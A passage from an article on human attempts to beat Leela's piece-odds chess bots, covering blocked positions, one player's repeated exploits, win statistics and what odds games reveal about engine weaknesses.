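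Blocked positions have been useful mainly against ordinary engines. *Knight Slays Dragon* describes a knight-odds match against Komodo in which the grandmaster David Smerdon used a stonewall of centre pawns. Black's light-squared bishop is normally a weakness in this opening, but Smerdon was a piece ahead and would have an extra bishop in the endgame. But Leela's odds bots often play for closed positions themselves, because a human who cannot exchange pieces or open lines has trouble using the extra material.

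A human who wants only a draw can still use a blocked position. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur who plays as Catecan, set up a wall of pawns against the rook-odds bot and moved his king back and forth between g1 and h1. One of these games lasted 125 moves. But even though he started each game a rook ahead, he drew only five of 14 and lost the other nine.

The bots also make some draws easy. In the queen-for-knight challenge, players noticed that Leela usually allowed a repetition of moves while it was far behind. The same thing happened in Jerusalem, where weaker players accepted these draws and stronger ones played on.

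### Whether practice helps

The most detailed record of repeated attempts is *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black*, by a Dutch club player with the username ArnieChipmunk. The player scored barely 1% in almost 1,000 games against the knight-odds bot.

Playing White, ArnieChipmunk noticed that the bot often put its bishop on g7 and castled early, which gave White time to push the h-pawn to h5 and attack the king. ArnieChipmunk resigned many games within three moves when this setup was unlikely to appear. The plan led first to a draw and then, after about 150 attempts, to a win. It is the closest thing in the article to a transferable strategy, but it is far from reliable.

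With Black, ArnieChipmunk came closer to a memorised win. In one line of the Center Game (1.e4 e5 2.d4 exd4 3.Qxd4), Black could return the extra piece for a pawn and reach an endgame that should be winning. The bot kept choosing the same plan there, which wasn't the best defence according to Stockfish. ArnieChipmunk lost the first handful of these endgames, but learned where to put the rook, king and pawns by correcting a little in each attempt. Between attempts, ArnieChipmunk often had to resign one game after another until the bot chose the Center Game again, and finally won at about three in the morning.

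A few weeks later, ArnieChipmunk beat the bot without its other knight, again after several attempts. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* explains that the knight-odds bot, unlike the queen and rook versions, doesn't avoid well-known openings. ArnieChipmunk chose the Philidor Countergambit (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 3.d4 f5) and used a rook sacrifice that Morphy devised in the nineteenth century. Neither article reports a second win with the same line, so we don't know how often either line would work.

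Practice alone is not enough. *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* (2024) includes one player's record of 216 losses, four draws and one win against the knight-odds bot. Mario Villanueva, an international master, lost 169 of 177 games in January 2025 and won two. David Paravyan, a strong grandmaster, won five of several hundred games.

Larger handicaps leave more room for improvement. Xiong had a losing record on the first day of the queen-for-knight challenge and a winning one by the end. He credited earlier practice in one-minute games against the queen-odds bot. Ansari played about 1,400 games against that bot, many of them very fast. He won only about 20%, but became much better at avoiding its stalemate tricks in winning endgames. A near-beginner who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess beat Leela in their ninth game, which Leela started without its bishops and knights.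 The player had relied on general advice from chess books, such as trading when ahead.

Some people score well, but mostly with a very large handicap, more time, or both. Kaufman usually beats the queen-odds bot in rapid games and loses to it in blitz. Among the million games, there seems to be no published case of a human whose line or plan wins consistently at knight odds.

### What the handicap changes

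A human who receives piece odds almost certainly starts with a won position and only has to avoid mistakes. A participant in the queen-for-knight discussion likewise said that the bot cannot win, or even draw, unless the human makes a mistake. Winning at odds therefore doesn't show that the human has found a flaw in the engine's judgement, whereas a win from the normal starting position probably would.

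The bots make exploitable mistakes, such as the poor defence in ArnieChipmunk's endgame. But they may make these mistakes because they were trained to beat people, so the mistakes are weak evidence that Stockfish, or Leela when it plays ordinary chess, makes similar ones.

Odds games are more informative about what happens after an exploit has worked. The Jerusalem players scored only 29% when they started with an extra rook, so trapping a rook would not guarantee a win even for a strong club player with plenty of time. The comparison isn't exact, because Stockfish doesn't set traps for humans as the odds bots do, and a player who wins a rook in the middlegame faces fewer enemy pieces. An exploit would be most useful if it led to a position with few pieces and no counterplay.

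The odds bots are also the best example in chess of training a program to exploit one kind of opponent. Researchers could try the same method against an engine by replacing the networks that imitate people with one that imitates Stockfish. The gain would probably be much smaller, because even strong humans make many more exploitable mistakes than Stockfish.

Joshi's experiments with ordinary chess suggest what such a search might find. When Leela played itself with L set to 5, it often entered positions that its network misjudged. In one case, a rook move would have kept the game level, but Leela pushed a pawn to d6. On a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), the network scored the new position at 0.004, while Joshi gives its real value as −0.82. The pawn move would have worked only against an opponent that hardly searched.
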